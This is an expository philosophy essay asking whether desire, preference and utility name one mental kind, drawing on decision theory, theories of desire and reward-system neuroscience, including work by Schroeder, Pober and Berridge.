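# Desire, preference and utility: whether they name one kind of mental state

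## The question and the notions it needs

A philosopher usually explains an action by what the person believed and desired. An economist explains it by what she preferred, and a decision theorist summarises both accounts in a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks her options. Suppose that Nora wants tea, prefers tea to coffee, and buys tea. "She wants tea" mentions one drink, "she prefers tea to coffee" compares two, and "she bought tea" reports something that anyone else in the shop could have seen. A single mental state may underlie all three descriptions. Wanting and preferring may instead be different states that happen to agree in this case. Or each word may cover several processes with little in common, so that wanting tea is one thing when Nora is thirsty and another when she passes the tea shelf on her usual round.

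The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea, to list the familiar effects of desire. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she will keep thinking about it, and she will judge that tea seems a good idea. Rival theories of desire differ over which of these effects, if any, makes her state a desire.

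### Conative states and the two-state model

Philosophers of mind commonly sort mental states by their "direction of fit". If Nora believes that there is tea in the tin and the tin is empty, her belief is wrong and she should change it. If she wants tea in the tin and the tin is empty, her desire is not wrong, and the remedy is to buy some. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define this metaphor. Some read it as a claim about what ought to conform to what, and others as one about what tends to cause what.

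A *conative state* is a mental state that sets a goal for an agent rather than representing how things are. A *desire* is a conative state with one thing or state of affairs as its object, as in wanting tea. A *preference* is a comparative attitude toward, or relation between, at least two options. The definition includes both "attitude" and "relation" because some writers use "preference" for a mental state, while others, including many economists, use it only for a pattern in choices.

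*Conative Phenomenology* traces the division between a knowing and a willing part of the mind back to at least Plato's *Republic*. In the usual modern form of this division, belief is the basic cognitive state, desire is the basic conative state, and philosophers explain other states as combinations of the two. To be glad that it is raining is to believe that it is raining and to desire that it rain; to be disappointed is to have the same belief but desire that it not rain. On the corresponding *two-state model* of action, beliefs and desires together produce intentional action, with no third basic kind of state involved. Nora, for example, goes to the shop because she wants tea and believes that the shop sells it.

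PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes two groups of opponents. Some philosophers hold that certain beliefs, especially moral ones, can motivate a person without help from a desire. Others accept the distinction between cognitive and conative states but deny that all conative states are desires. They argue that an intention to buy tea, for example, is neither a desire nor a desire plus a belief.

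In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) observed that much of economics, psychology and philosophy relies on a model of the mind with cognitive and conative states, but that researchers had overlooked whether the conative states are fundamentally like desires, each with its own object, or like preferences, which are comparative. Philosophers use the term "pro attitudes" for a wider group that includes craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and wishing never to have been born. They disagree about whether that group is one state or many.

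### From preference to utility

Decision theorists usually start from preference. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begin with *weak preference*: an agent weakly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as preferable as B. If she weakly prefers A to B and not B to A, she strictly prefers A. If she weakly prefers each to the other, she is indifferent. Two conditions then make her preferences an ordering:

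- *Completeness*: for any two options A and B, she weakly prefers A to B or B to A.
- *Transitivity*: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C.

Completeness is easy to doubt, because someone may have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. The seriousness of this doubt depends on what preferences are. If they are patterns in choices, completeness is almost guaranteed, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If they are judgments, she may not have made one. Most decision theorists therefore follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other requirements.

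The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a man finds coffee at least as good as cocoa and tea at least as good as coffee, but strictly prefers cocoa to tea. He starts with cocoa, swaps it for coffee, swaps the coffee for tea, and then pays ten pence to swap the tea for cocoa. He has agreed to every step and ends up with what he started with, minus ten pence. Larry Temkin and others are not persuaded that preferences must be transitive, because different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed may matter between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome answers that if the comparison really changes how desirable a car is, the description of the car left something out.

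A *utility function* represents an agent's preference ordering by assigning numbers to options, so that A gets at least as high a number as B exactly when the agent weakly prefers A to B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

A function of this sort is *ordinal*, meaning that it fixes only the order of the options. If Nora ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Averaging such numbers makes no sense. If four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5, an even chance of the options at 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of the options at 0 and 5 averages only 2.5. Replacing 5 with 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now comes out ahead, although nothing about the agent has changed.

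Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more out of preferences by including gambles among the options. Let A be tea, B coffee and C cocoa, and set A's utility at 1 and C's at 0. Offer Nora a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that yields either tea or cocoa, and vary the chances until she is indifferent. Suppose that this happens when the lottery gives a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of cocoa. Then coffee has the same utility as the lottery:

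u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If she had been indifferent at a 0.1 chance of tea, she would have preferred coffee to cocoa only slightly. The numbers now represent the distances between her preferences as well as their order. The zero and the unit are still conventional, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If cocoa is set at 1 and tea at 5, coffee is at 3.8, which is still seven tenths of the way up. For the same reason, we can't use the numbers to compare different people's preferences. Nora and a friend may both put coffee at 0.7 even if she loves tea and he only dislikes it less than the other drinks.

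The calculation assumes that Nora values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the sum of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function represents preferences over lotteries as maximising expected utility if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive and also satisfy *continuity* (if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C) and *independence* (if she weakly prefers B to A, she also weakly prefers a lottery that includes B to one that has A in its place and is otherwise identical). This is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described as maximising some utility function. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a version for cases where the probabilities are not given. His theorem derives both a probability function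 and a utility function from preferences alone. On the standard interpretation, the first represents the agent's beliefs and the second her desires.

Real people often fail to meet the conditions. Maurice Allais devised the classic case in the early 1950s. In one version, which uses a draw from 100 tickets, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many would also rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function over those sums of money fits both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such people make a mistake or whether the description of the prizes omits something, such as the regret of losing a sure thing.

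### What a representation theorem leaves open

If Nora meets every condition, she can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't follow that anything in her does the maximising. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg compare a bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser of expected utility, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his old preferences. The theorem still yields the same two functions for Holmes, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

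Someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are nothing more than preferences will reject the Holmes case as impossible. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses the term "constructivists" for people who hold such a view about degrees of belief. Realists, by contrast, take degrees of belief to be psychologically real and to help cause preferences. The paper builds on an example by Lyle Zynda that challenges a simple realism. The example replaces every probability p in the agent's beliefs with 9p + 1 and changes the decision rule to match. The new rule multiplies 9p + 1 by the outcome's utility u, then subtracts u. Each term becomes (9p + 1)u − u, which is 9pu. The total is nine times the old expected utility, so the ranking of the agent's acts doesn't change.

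A realist can plausibly dismiss that as a change of notation, as the paper does. Another of its constructions is harder to dismiss. If an outcome's utility may vary with the state of the world in which it occurs, one can change the agent's probabilities enough that a different event counts as likelier, then adjust the utilities to compensate, so that the preferences are again the same. Even a full record of Nora's preferences would therefore not determine what she desires and how strongly, unless something else fixes her beliefs or limits the form her utilities may take.

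### When a word names one mental kind

A *mental kind* is a class of mental states that are similar enough in structure or causal role to support explanations and predictions across the class. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths describes a natural kind as a category that allows reliable extrapolation from a sample to the whole, as when a zoologist learns about a species by studying a few of its members. How well a category supports extrapolation is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict. For example, the category "domestic pet" is useless in physiology but might be of some use in social psychology.

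A term can have a clear definition without naming a kind. "Superlunary" applies to whatever lies outside the orbit of the moon, which is precise, but astronomers since Galileo have not thought that such objects form a kind. A neat analysis of the word "desire" would therefore leave open whether desires form one. A kind also does not need a strict definition. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, finds the search for essences less plausible than an account on which members of a kind share a loose cluster of properties held together by causal connections.

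Some philosophers use a two-step method to find out whether a word from everyday psychology names a kind. They first identify the causal role that people ordinarily associate with the word, then look to psychology and neuroscience for what fills it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, traces the method to Griffiths, who drew on Hilary Putnam's work on the meaning of kind terms, and likens its treatment of mental states to David Lewis's. Pober takes the role of desire to be motivating intentional action. If a single neural kind fills the role, these philosophers identify the mental state with that kind, at least loosely. Otherwise, they drop the word from the scientific vocabulary.

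"Jade" is the standard example of a word that fails to name one kind. It covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, although people use it as if it named one, as "malachite" does. A geologist has to explain the origins of the two minerals separately and cannot carry findings about one over to the other.

Griffiths argued that emotion is like jade. A man in a queue outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back and spins round with a threatening face, his body ready for a fight. His anger is fast and automatic, and it depends on old brain structures that humans share with many other vertebrates. Another person reflects on the slow decay of a marriage and feels deep guilt, which can last through hours of negotiation with lawyers and shape the decisions made. Griffiths concluded that a theory of the first episode would not explain the second, so a science of the mind needs more than one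 theory of emotion.

Critics replied that the two share a common core. Simon Blackburn pointed to Antonio Damasio's evidence that complex decision-making has to draw on the brain's older emotional systems. Griffiths answered that the quick responses also occur without the complex ones, and can even contradict them, as in phobias. The exact divisions have not held up well, and according to *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, by a co-author of his, Griffiths no longer finds the line between basic and "higher cognitive" emotions useful. *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* goes further and reviews evidence against the assumption that even anger, sadness and fear each have their own causal mechanism.

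The method can give three results, and the jade example by itself obscures one of them. A word may name a *kind defined by mechanism*, whose members have the same internal workings, as all jadeite has the same structure. It may name a *kind defined by causal role*, whose members do the same job by different means, as bat wings and bird wings have similar aerodynamic properties but very different internal structures. Or it may be a *mere label*, like "round and green things", which covers Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls but supports no further conclusion about either.

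Philosophers disagree about how much a shared role matters. Griffiths thinks it is of little use to psychology, because psychologists study mechanisms, and similarities that come from doing the same job tend to disappear at the level of mechanism. Fear in a rat and fear in an octopus are both responses to danger, but he would not expect findings about the rat's brain to apply to the octopus. Khalidi notes, however, that different neural structures may carry out the same psychological function, and that some researchers expect no neat match between psychological and neural categories. If they are right, "desire" would not be a mere label just because two mechanisms lay behind it. One could still predict that people who want tea and believe that the shop sells it will tend to go there, though not what a given drug or brain injury would do to them all.

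*Heterogeneity* is the claim that the states people call desires, or preferences, do not form one mental kind. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify whether the states lack only a common mechanism or also a common role, because evidence that they lack a common mechanism is much easier to find.

### Three questions

Whether desire is one kind, whether preference is one kind, and whether desire and preference are the same kind are separate questions, though writers often treat them as one. All desires might depend on a single system in the brain while preferences did not. Nora might rank tea above coffee because her desire for tea is stronger than her desire for coffee, but rank one pension plan above another by applying a rule of thumb on the spot. Desire and preference might also each be one kind and still be distinct from each other, as jadeite and nephrite are. If either is heterogeneous,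 the question whether they are the same kind has no single answer, because some preferences might be just pairs of desires while others are not.

Representation theorems show that one can derive how strongly a minimally rational agent prefers each thing to the others from a large enough set of pairwise preferences. This does not settle the last question, because it does not show that the strength of a desire just is a fact about preferences. The derivation would work equally well if Nora had separate desires of definite strengths that caused her preferences, or if she made only comparisons and had no separate desires at all.

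## What counts as a desire

Most theories of desire treat one of its familiar effects, such as action or pleasure, as essential and the others as typical. The choice of theory matters a great deal for people and animals that show only some of these effects, but not for Nora, who shows them all.

### The main theories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to desire p (where p is a state of affairs, such as Nora's drinking tea) is to be disposed to bring p about. One objection is that a woman with a stutter would then want to stutter, because she is disposed to do it. The version that Michael Smith defends adds belief: to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. The disposition need not lead to action. Janet may want a mango but stay at home because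 she can't face the shops. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead define desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action, whether or not it currently disposes anyone to act.

In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) complain that most philosophers since Hume have assumed some version of the action theory but few have defended it in detail.

On a theory associated with Galen Strawson, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that p, and displeasure when it seems that not-p. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and cannot behave in any way, but who care a great deal about the local weather. They seem to want sunshine although they have no disposition to act. Carolyn Morillo went further and identified desires with episodes of pleasure. She held that these episodes, together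 with beliefs, cause action, and so play the role people ascribe to desires. One objection is that people normally feel pleasure as a result of getting what they want, and an effect cannot be the same thing as its cause.

Strawson's version also has trouble with desires that disappear once a person believes they will be fulfilled. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies describes Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. Once she believes she will, she loses interest, so she is not disposed to be pleased by the news. Smithies therefore replaces belief with imagination. On this account, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when imagining that p, or displeasure in what one imagines when imagining that not-p.

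Other philosophers define desire in terms of goodness. The oldest version, perhaps held by Socrates, is that to desire p is to believe that p is good. David Lewis argued that this view conflicts with decision theory. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie replaced the belief with something closer to perception, holding that to desire p is for p to *appear* good. An appearance can persist after a person stops believing it, as when two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021) gives the example of Tom, who wants a slice of cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist, and so believes the coating now counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. If his desire had been a belief about what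 was good or what he had reason to do, it should have disappeared when he stopped believing that.

In T. M. Scanlon's "directed-attention" sense, a person desires p if the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to apparent reasons for p. Scanlon offered this as a sufficient condition for desire, not a complete theory, because it describes only desires that are active at the moment. One can extend the account to other desires by saying that to desire p is to be *disposed* to have one's attention drawn in this way. Even then, it covers only attention to apparent reasons, whereas a fan who wants her team to win will notice any news of the match, including news that gives her no reason to want anything.

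According to holistic theories, no single feature is essential to desire. A creature desires p if it has enough of the features above, and perhaps of others, such as the tendency of creatures to want what they need to survive. Few holists give a full list or say how many features are enough. For Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual causal roles. For Donald Davidson, a desire is a state of the whole creature, and a creature has a desire if its behaviour warrants interpreting it that way, given general principles such as the principle that creatures take the means to their ends.

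All of these theories except Morillo's rest mainly on reflection about cases, unlike Timothy Schroeder's, which identifies desire with a mechanism of reward-based learning.

### Five hard cases

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault (miss both serves and lose the point), and who becomes so nervous that he serves that way. Someone wishes that pi were a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), although mathematicians have proved that it isn't. A parent goes to a dull school meeting only because she thinks she ought to. A rat keeps away from a cat.

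Applied to these cases, the definitions give the following answers to the question whether there is a desire to do or have the thing in question:

| Theory | Radios | Double fault | Rational pi | Dull meeting | Rat and cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, with belief | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pleasure | no | no | yes | no | yes, if it has feelings |
| Belief in goodness | no | no | yes | yes | no |
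| Appearance of goodness | no | no | yes | probably not | doubtful |
| Attention to reasons | no | no | yes | unclear | no |
| Holistic | probably not | no | probably | borderline | probably |

The radio case has been the most damaging objection to the action theory. Quinn argued that the radio man's state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside. Smithies adds the premise that every desire for something for its own sake gives a person some reason to act, and concludes that the radio man has no such desire. Smithies thinks the man lacks any pleasure in the thought of radios being on. Oddie agrees that there is no desire but thinks the man lacks an appearance of goodness.

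Döring and Eker, whose contribution Lauria and Deonna summarise, draw neither conclusion. They argue that the man would be just as baffling if he did think it good to turn on radios, because that opinion would need explaining too. They suggest that he has an urge unconnected to the longer-term plans and policies that usually come with desires. In reply, Lauria and Deonna ask whether a strange desire might still justify an action. Someone who saw turning on radios as good would arguably be irrational not to do it, however odd her opinion. The case is good evidence that a disposition to act is not enough for what people ordinarily call a desire, but it does not settle what else is needed.

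An action theorist has better answers to the tennis case. The player is disposed to do only one of the things he believes would produce a double fault. He has no tendency to hit the ball over the fence, which would work at least as well. If "whatever one believes is likely to bring p about" is read literally, he doesn't meet the definition. The functional version also excludes him, because his belief about the serve does not have the function of bringing about a double fault.

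The wish that pi were rational raises the opposite problem, because the action theory seems to exclude a desire when nobody can do anything to fulfil it. Some action theorists reply that the state is only a wish. Others reply that the person does have a disposition to act, but that reasonable people would hardly ever act on it. Calling the state a wish preserves the definition, but the wish may still resemble Nora's desire for tea in everything except action. The person likes the thought of a rational pi, thinks it would be good, and keeps thinking about its advantages.

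The case of the dull meeting separates the two goodness theories. The parent believes it is good to go, but Stampe notes that one can consistently believe a thing is good even though it does not *seem* good. She has a desire in Scanlon's sense if her attention keeps returning to the reasons for going, but not if she simply notes the date and turns up. Smithies accepts that someone who takes no pleasure at all in the thought of doing her duty has no desire to do it. She acts because she believes it is right. This is a natural view, but it means giving up the two-state model, on which a belief never produces an action without a desire.

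Rats are a problem for any theory on which desire requires representing goodness or reasons. It is hard to believe that a rat has the concept of a reason, and only slightly easier to believe that being far from a cat appears good to it in Oddie's sense. Alex Gregory, who thinks that desires are beliefs about reasons, suggests that animals may either have a minimal grasp of reasons or have drives rather than desires. Shaw objects to making desire so intellectual. He argues that if a small child who can't yet think about reasons wants ice cream, her desire makes it just as rational for her to choose it as an adult's would. Smithies's version of the pleasure theory is also more demanding than it looks, because it requires imagination. He accepts that some simple animals may have likes and dislikes but no desires.

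The action and pleasure theories give different answers in four of the five cases. The radio man and the parent have a disposition to act without the pleasure, and the person who wishes that pi were rational has the pleasure without the disposition. Several philosophers have concluded from cases like these that the two theories describe different things that people call "desire", and so are not rivals.

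### The argument from ambiguity

In *The Two Senses of Desire* (1986), Wayne Davis distinguishes *appetitive* from *volitive* desire. Appetitive desire is for things that a person finds appealing and views with pleasure. Volitive desire rests on reasons, responds to value judgments, and is present whenever someone intends to do something. It is also the better guide to what a person will do. Davis holds that appetitive desires influence volitive ones but not the reverse. For example, liking tea can lead someone to decide to drink it, but deciding to visit the dentist doesn't make the visit appealing.

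In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) finds much the same distinction in a dozen or so writers and draws it in plainer terms. A person has a *behavioural* desire for something if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. She has a *genuine-attraction* desire if the thing appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood starts from Justin Gosling's example of a man who has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart he goes to visit him. He says afterwards that he did not want to go at all. A listener might object that he was free to take the walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both seem to be right, and Heathwood's explanation is that they use "want" in different senses.

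The strength of a desire also means something different in each sense. Behavioural strength depends on what the person would choose. She most wants the option she would take, next most wants the one she would take if that were unavailable, and so on. This ranking may be only ordinal. The strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to her. Heathwood borrows a case from Fred Feldman to show how far the two can differ. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and if she had to choose, she would put that above almost anything else she wants that day. But she knows it won't happen and feels nothing about it.

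The case for two states, rather than only two uses of a word, needs three premises:

1. A person can be disposed to pursue something without being attracted to it, and can be attracted to something without being disposed to pursue it.
2. The disposition and the attraction explain different things.
3. If two conditions can occur apart and explain different things, they are different mental states.

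It follows that "desire" covers at least two states.

Heathwood's example of a smoker supports the claim about explanation. A man who has resolved to quit spends a month craving cigarettes without smoking one. In the behavioural sense he gets what he most wants at every moment, but he has a miserable month. His resolve explains why he didn't smoke, and his craving explains why the month was so bad. Heathwood is interested in well-being, and he concludes that only satisfying genuine-attraction desires makes a person's life go better.

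The claim that attraction and disposition can each occur without the other is less secure in one direction. People often do things that hold no appeal for them, but it is much harder to find an attraction without any disposition to act on it. Gosling's man did not take his walk, but he would have if the note hadn't come, so he had the disposition and something else outweighed it. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that conflicting desires involve conflicting dispositions that a person has at the same time. Someone who wants coffee for the taste but wants to avoid it for the sake of her sleep is disposed both to drink it and to avoid it.

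Clearer examples of attraction without a matching disposition are exotic. Besides the Weather Watchers, there is Lewis's imagined madman. In Smithies's version, he hates the pain of a flame on his hand as anyone would, but his psychology is abnormal, so the pain moves him to keep his hand there. Heathwood isn't sure whether an attraction can entirely fail to motivate, and notes that most writers seem to assume it can't. If they are right, attraction always comes with a disposition, and the everyday cases show at most that some dispositions to pursue things come with attraction and others don't.

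A rival explanation of why people say they did not want to do what they did requires no second sense of "want". *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* points out that "I don't want to go to the dentist" may mean either that the speaker has no desire to go or that she has a desire not to go, even if she also has a desire to go. "I really don't want to go" must have the latter meaning, since nobody can lack a desire strongly. The paper adds that people have some slight desire for a great many things, so a desire is usually worth mentioning only if it is strong or unusual, and people may deny having one that is weak or too obvious to need stating. On this account, Gosling's man had both a desire to visit his acquaintance and a desire not to, and reported the one his listener might not have guessed.

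This removes much of the linguistic evidence, but the man's attitudes to the walk and the visit still differ, because he looked forward only to the walk. Heathwood makes the same point "language aside", and the argument is stronger without any appeal to what people say.

### One state with several effects, or a cluster

One can accept that difference and still deny that there are two states. A desire may have effects that do not appear on every occasion, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Maria Alvarez, another contributor Lauria and Deonna discuss, thinks desires are dispositions that can show in actions, in words and in feelings such as anticipated pleasure. To have a desire, a person must show it in at least one of these ways, but no particular one is required.

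Some cases fit the view that a desire can stay the same while its effects vary. Smithies describes Barbara, who asks a bartender to leave a match on because she wants to keep watching it. Normally she would be pleased when he did, but she is depressed without knowing it and feels nothing. Her depression seems to block a disposition to pleasure that she still has. Similarly, a father may do more for his daughter when he is rested than when he is tired. He may also feel worse about a dog bite than about chickenpox that would do her as much harm. Yet he cares about her welfare to the same degree in each case, and it would be strange to say that his desire gets stronger whenever he is rested.

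But anyone who explains a missing effect in this way has to say what is blocking it. In Barbara's case it is depression. Nothing similar is wrong with Gosling's man, who feels a lively longing for the walk while feeling none for the visit. Quinn's description of the radio man also gives no hint of a hidden pleasure that something keeps from appearing. If a defender of the single state insists that the disposition to pleasure must be there anyway, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against her claim.

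She could instead drop the claim that every desire disposes a person to pleasure, and treat desire as one state with two magnitudes. Hume wrote of "calm and violent passions" and observed that a passion's influence on the will is not proportional to its violence. Heathwood concedes that this would suit him as well as two states would. As long as either magnitude can be zero, any claim about two states can be restated as a claim about one state with two magnitudes, and his theory of well-being needs only the magnitudes.

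This concession damages the argument from ambiguity more than Heathwood suggests. The premise that conditions which can occur apart must be different states looks much less obvious once the same facts can be described in terms of a single state. The cases do show that one number is not enough to describe how strong a desire is. Anyone reporting how strongly Lois wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur has to say whether they mean how she would choose or how she feels.

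One can also resist the conclusion by treating desire as a cluster of causally connected features, of the sort Khalidi has in mind, with no single feature that every desire must have. A holistic theory of desire can take this form. The parent at the dull meeting and the person who wishes that pi were rational would then have desires that are atypical in different ways, and neither case would show that there are two kinds.

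The causal connections matter, because without them "enough of the features" is only a rule for using a word. Some connections plainly exist, since people tend to pursue what attracts them and attend to it. But if Davis is right, reasons, judgments of value, intention and choice tend to occur together, as do appeal, enthusiasm and pleasure, and influence runs mainly from the second group to the first. The cluster account itself would then favour two kinds over one. Heathwood's examples also show how mixed ordinary motives are. Someone who gives a friend the last slice of pizza out of principle will often be pleased to see the friend enjoy it, and would have felt a little ashamed of taking it. The imaginary case of the radio man therefore cannot settle whether there is one cluster or two, because that depends on how regularly these features occur together in actual people and animals, and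 on what connects them.

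## Whether one mechanism lies behind wanting

A single brain system could connect the features of desire by producing them all. If one system made people pursue things, enjoy them and attend to them, that would explain why these effects so often occur together, and desire would be a good candidate for a kind of mental state defined by its mechanism. Timothy Schroeder argues that such a system exists. Several experiments on rats have, in different ways, made his claim harder to defend.

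### Desire as a state of the reward system

Schroeder proposed his theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). It concerns the brain's reward system, a circuit in the midbrain and basal ganglia that releases dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder takes this system to be the only common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts associated with desire. He argues that its output is a form of unconscious learning, and that to desire p is therefore to use representations of p to drive this learning.

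"Reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers the learning, whether or not anyone has earned it. Pober repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner approaches, his partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to take that step next time. The smile was a reward, so on this theory Juan wanted it, presumably as a sign of his partner's approval.

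The signal depends on the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 unit of reward shortly after a light comes on, and each error changes its expectation by half the error.

- *Trial 1*: when the light comes on, the monkey expects nothing. The juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, so the expected reward after a light rises to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
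- *Trial 2*: the juice produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the expected reward rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

After many trials, the expected reward is close to 1 by the time the juice arrives, so the juice produces almost no error. The monkey still can't predict the light, so the light now raises its expected reward from 0 to about 1, which also counts as a positive error. The learning signal should therefore move from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1 and the expectation falls.

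Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported this pattern in 1992. Their monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, activity in the dopamine system jumped when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, it jumped at the light instead.

The theory gives attractive answers in some of the cases that divide its rivals. Nothing suggests that a radio's being on is a reward for Quinn's radio man, so Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that he has no desire for it. The parent at the dull meeting may want to do her duty without enjoying the meeting, since the theory implies only that she will feel slightly better when she notices signs that she is doing her duty. A tired father can want his daughter's welfare as much as he did when rested, because the strength of his desire depends on the learning signal, not on how much he does for her.

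Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or to feel anything about the weather, as long as it could represent sunshine and learn in the right way. Many people find this hard to believe. Arpaly and Schroeder reply, in effect, that the familiar effects of desire help people identify desire but do not define it.

The theory also unifies desire less than it first seems to. It covers only *intrinsic* desires, in which a person wants something for its own sake. If Nora wants tea only because she wants to be warm, Arpaly and Schroeder trace her desire for tea to an intrinsic desire and a belief. They also assign aversions to a "punishment" system that runs in parallel with the reward system, so even on their view, wanting a drink and wanting not to get hurt depend on different systems.

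### Received or expected reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong ones. The system calculates both how much reward the animal is getting now and how much it is about to get. Arpaly and Schroeder define desire by what is rewarding when it arrives. Pober instead holds that to desire p is to expect, through the reward system, that p will be rewarding, so a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming.

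Two of Pober's examples show the difference. Marge has never tasted frog legs and the thought of them disgusts her, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and orders them on later occasions. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer has not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober finds both results wrong. It is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs at the party, and that Homer wanted the bar very much until he bit into it.

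Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken but did not know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste but wrongly believed the bar would have it. Pober accepts that this answer is consistent but puts more weight on an argument about timing. Desires are supposed to cause people to try to get things, and trying comes before getting. The system's expected reward rises as soon as the light comes on, but its record of received reward changes only when the juice arrives, which is too late to explain why the monkey pressed the lever.

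This shows that expected reward is the nearer cause of action, but not quite that desire must be the nearer cause. The monkey expects juice to be rewarding because juice was rewarding in the past, so a lasting disposition to be rewarded by juice also causes it to press, one step further back. Marge is a better case for Pober, because at the party she had no such history with frog legs.

Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected the idea that desires are expectations, arguing that a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and how its owner uses it. A belief that it will be sunny tomorrow and a desire that it be sunny represent the same thing and differ only in use, so an expectation can be a desire if its owner uses it as one. The reply is plausible, but it means that whether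 a state is a desire depends partly on its role, not on the mechanism alone.

The choice between the theories affects how much to blame addicts. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, and on Pober's interpretation they make the reward system overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the extra motivation this produces is not part of the addict's desire. Because they think people deserve blame only for what their intrinsic desires lead them to do, they conclude that the addict is less to blame. If desires are states of expected reward, the extra motivation is part of the desire and the argument fails. Pober notes that the findings on addiction come from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who do not think the brain structures involved calculate expected or received reward at all.

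### Rats that enjoy sugar and do not seek it

Berridge and Robinson divide reward into parts. "Liking" is the pleasure an animal gets from receiving a reward. "Wanting", which they also call *incentive salience*, is a process that makes a reward, or a sign of one, attractive and hard to ignore. They put both words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. The psychologist Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine carries the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The idea became popular, but he later withdrew it. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve beside food unless they are fed by tube, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. If dopamine carried pleasure, they would starve because food no longer pleased them.

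Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this explanation with a measure of pleasure that does not require a rat to seek anything. They ran a solution into the rat's mouth through a small tube and counted the rat's reactions in slow-motion video. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human infants, apes and monkeys also react differently to sweet and bitter tastes, and some of their expressions resemble the rats'.

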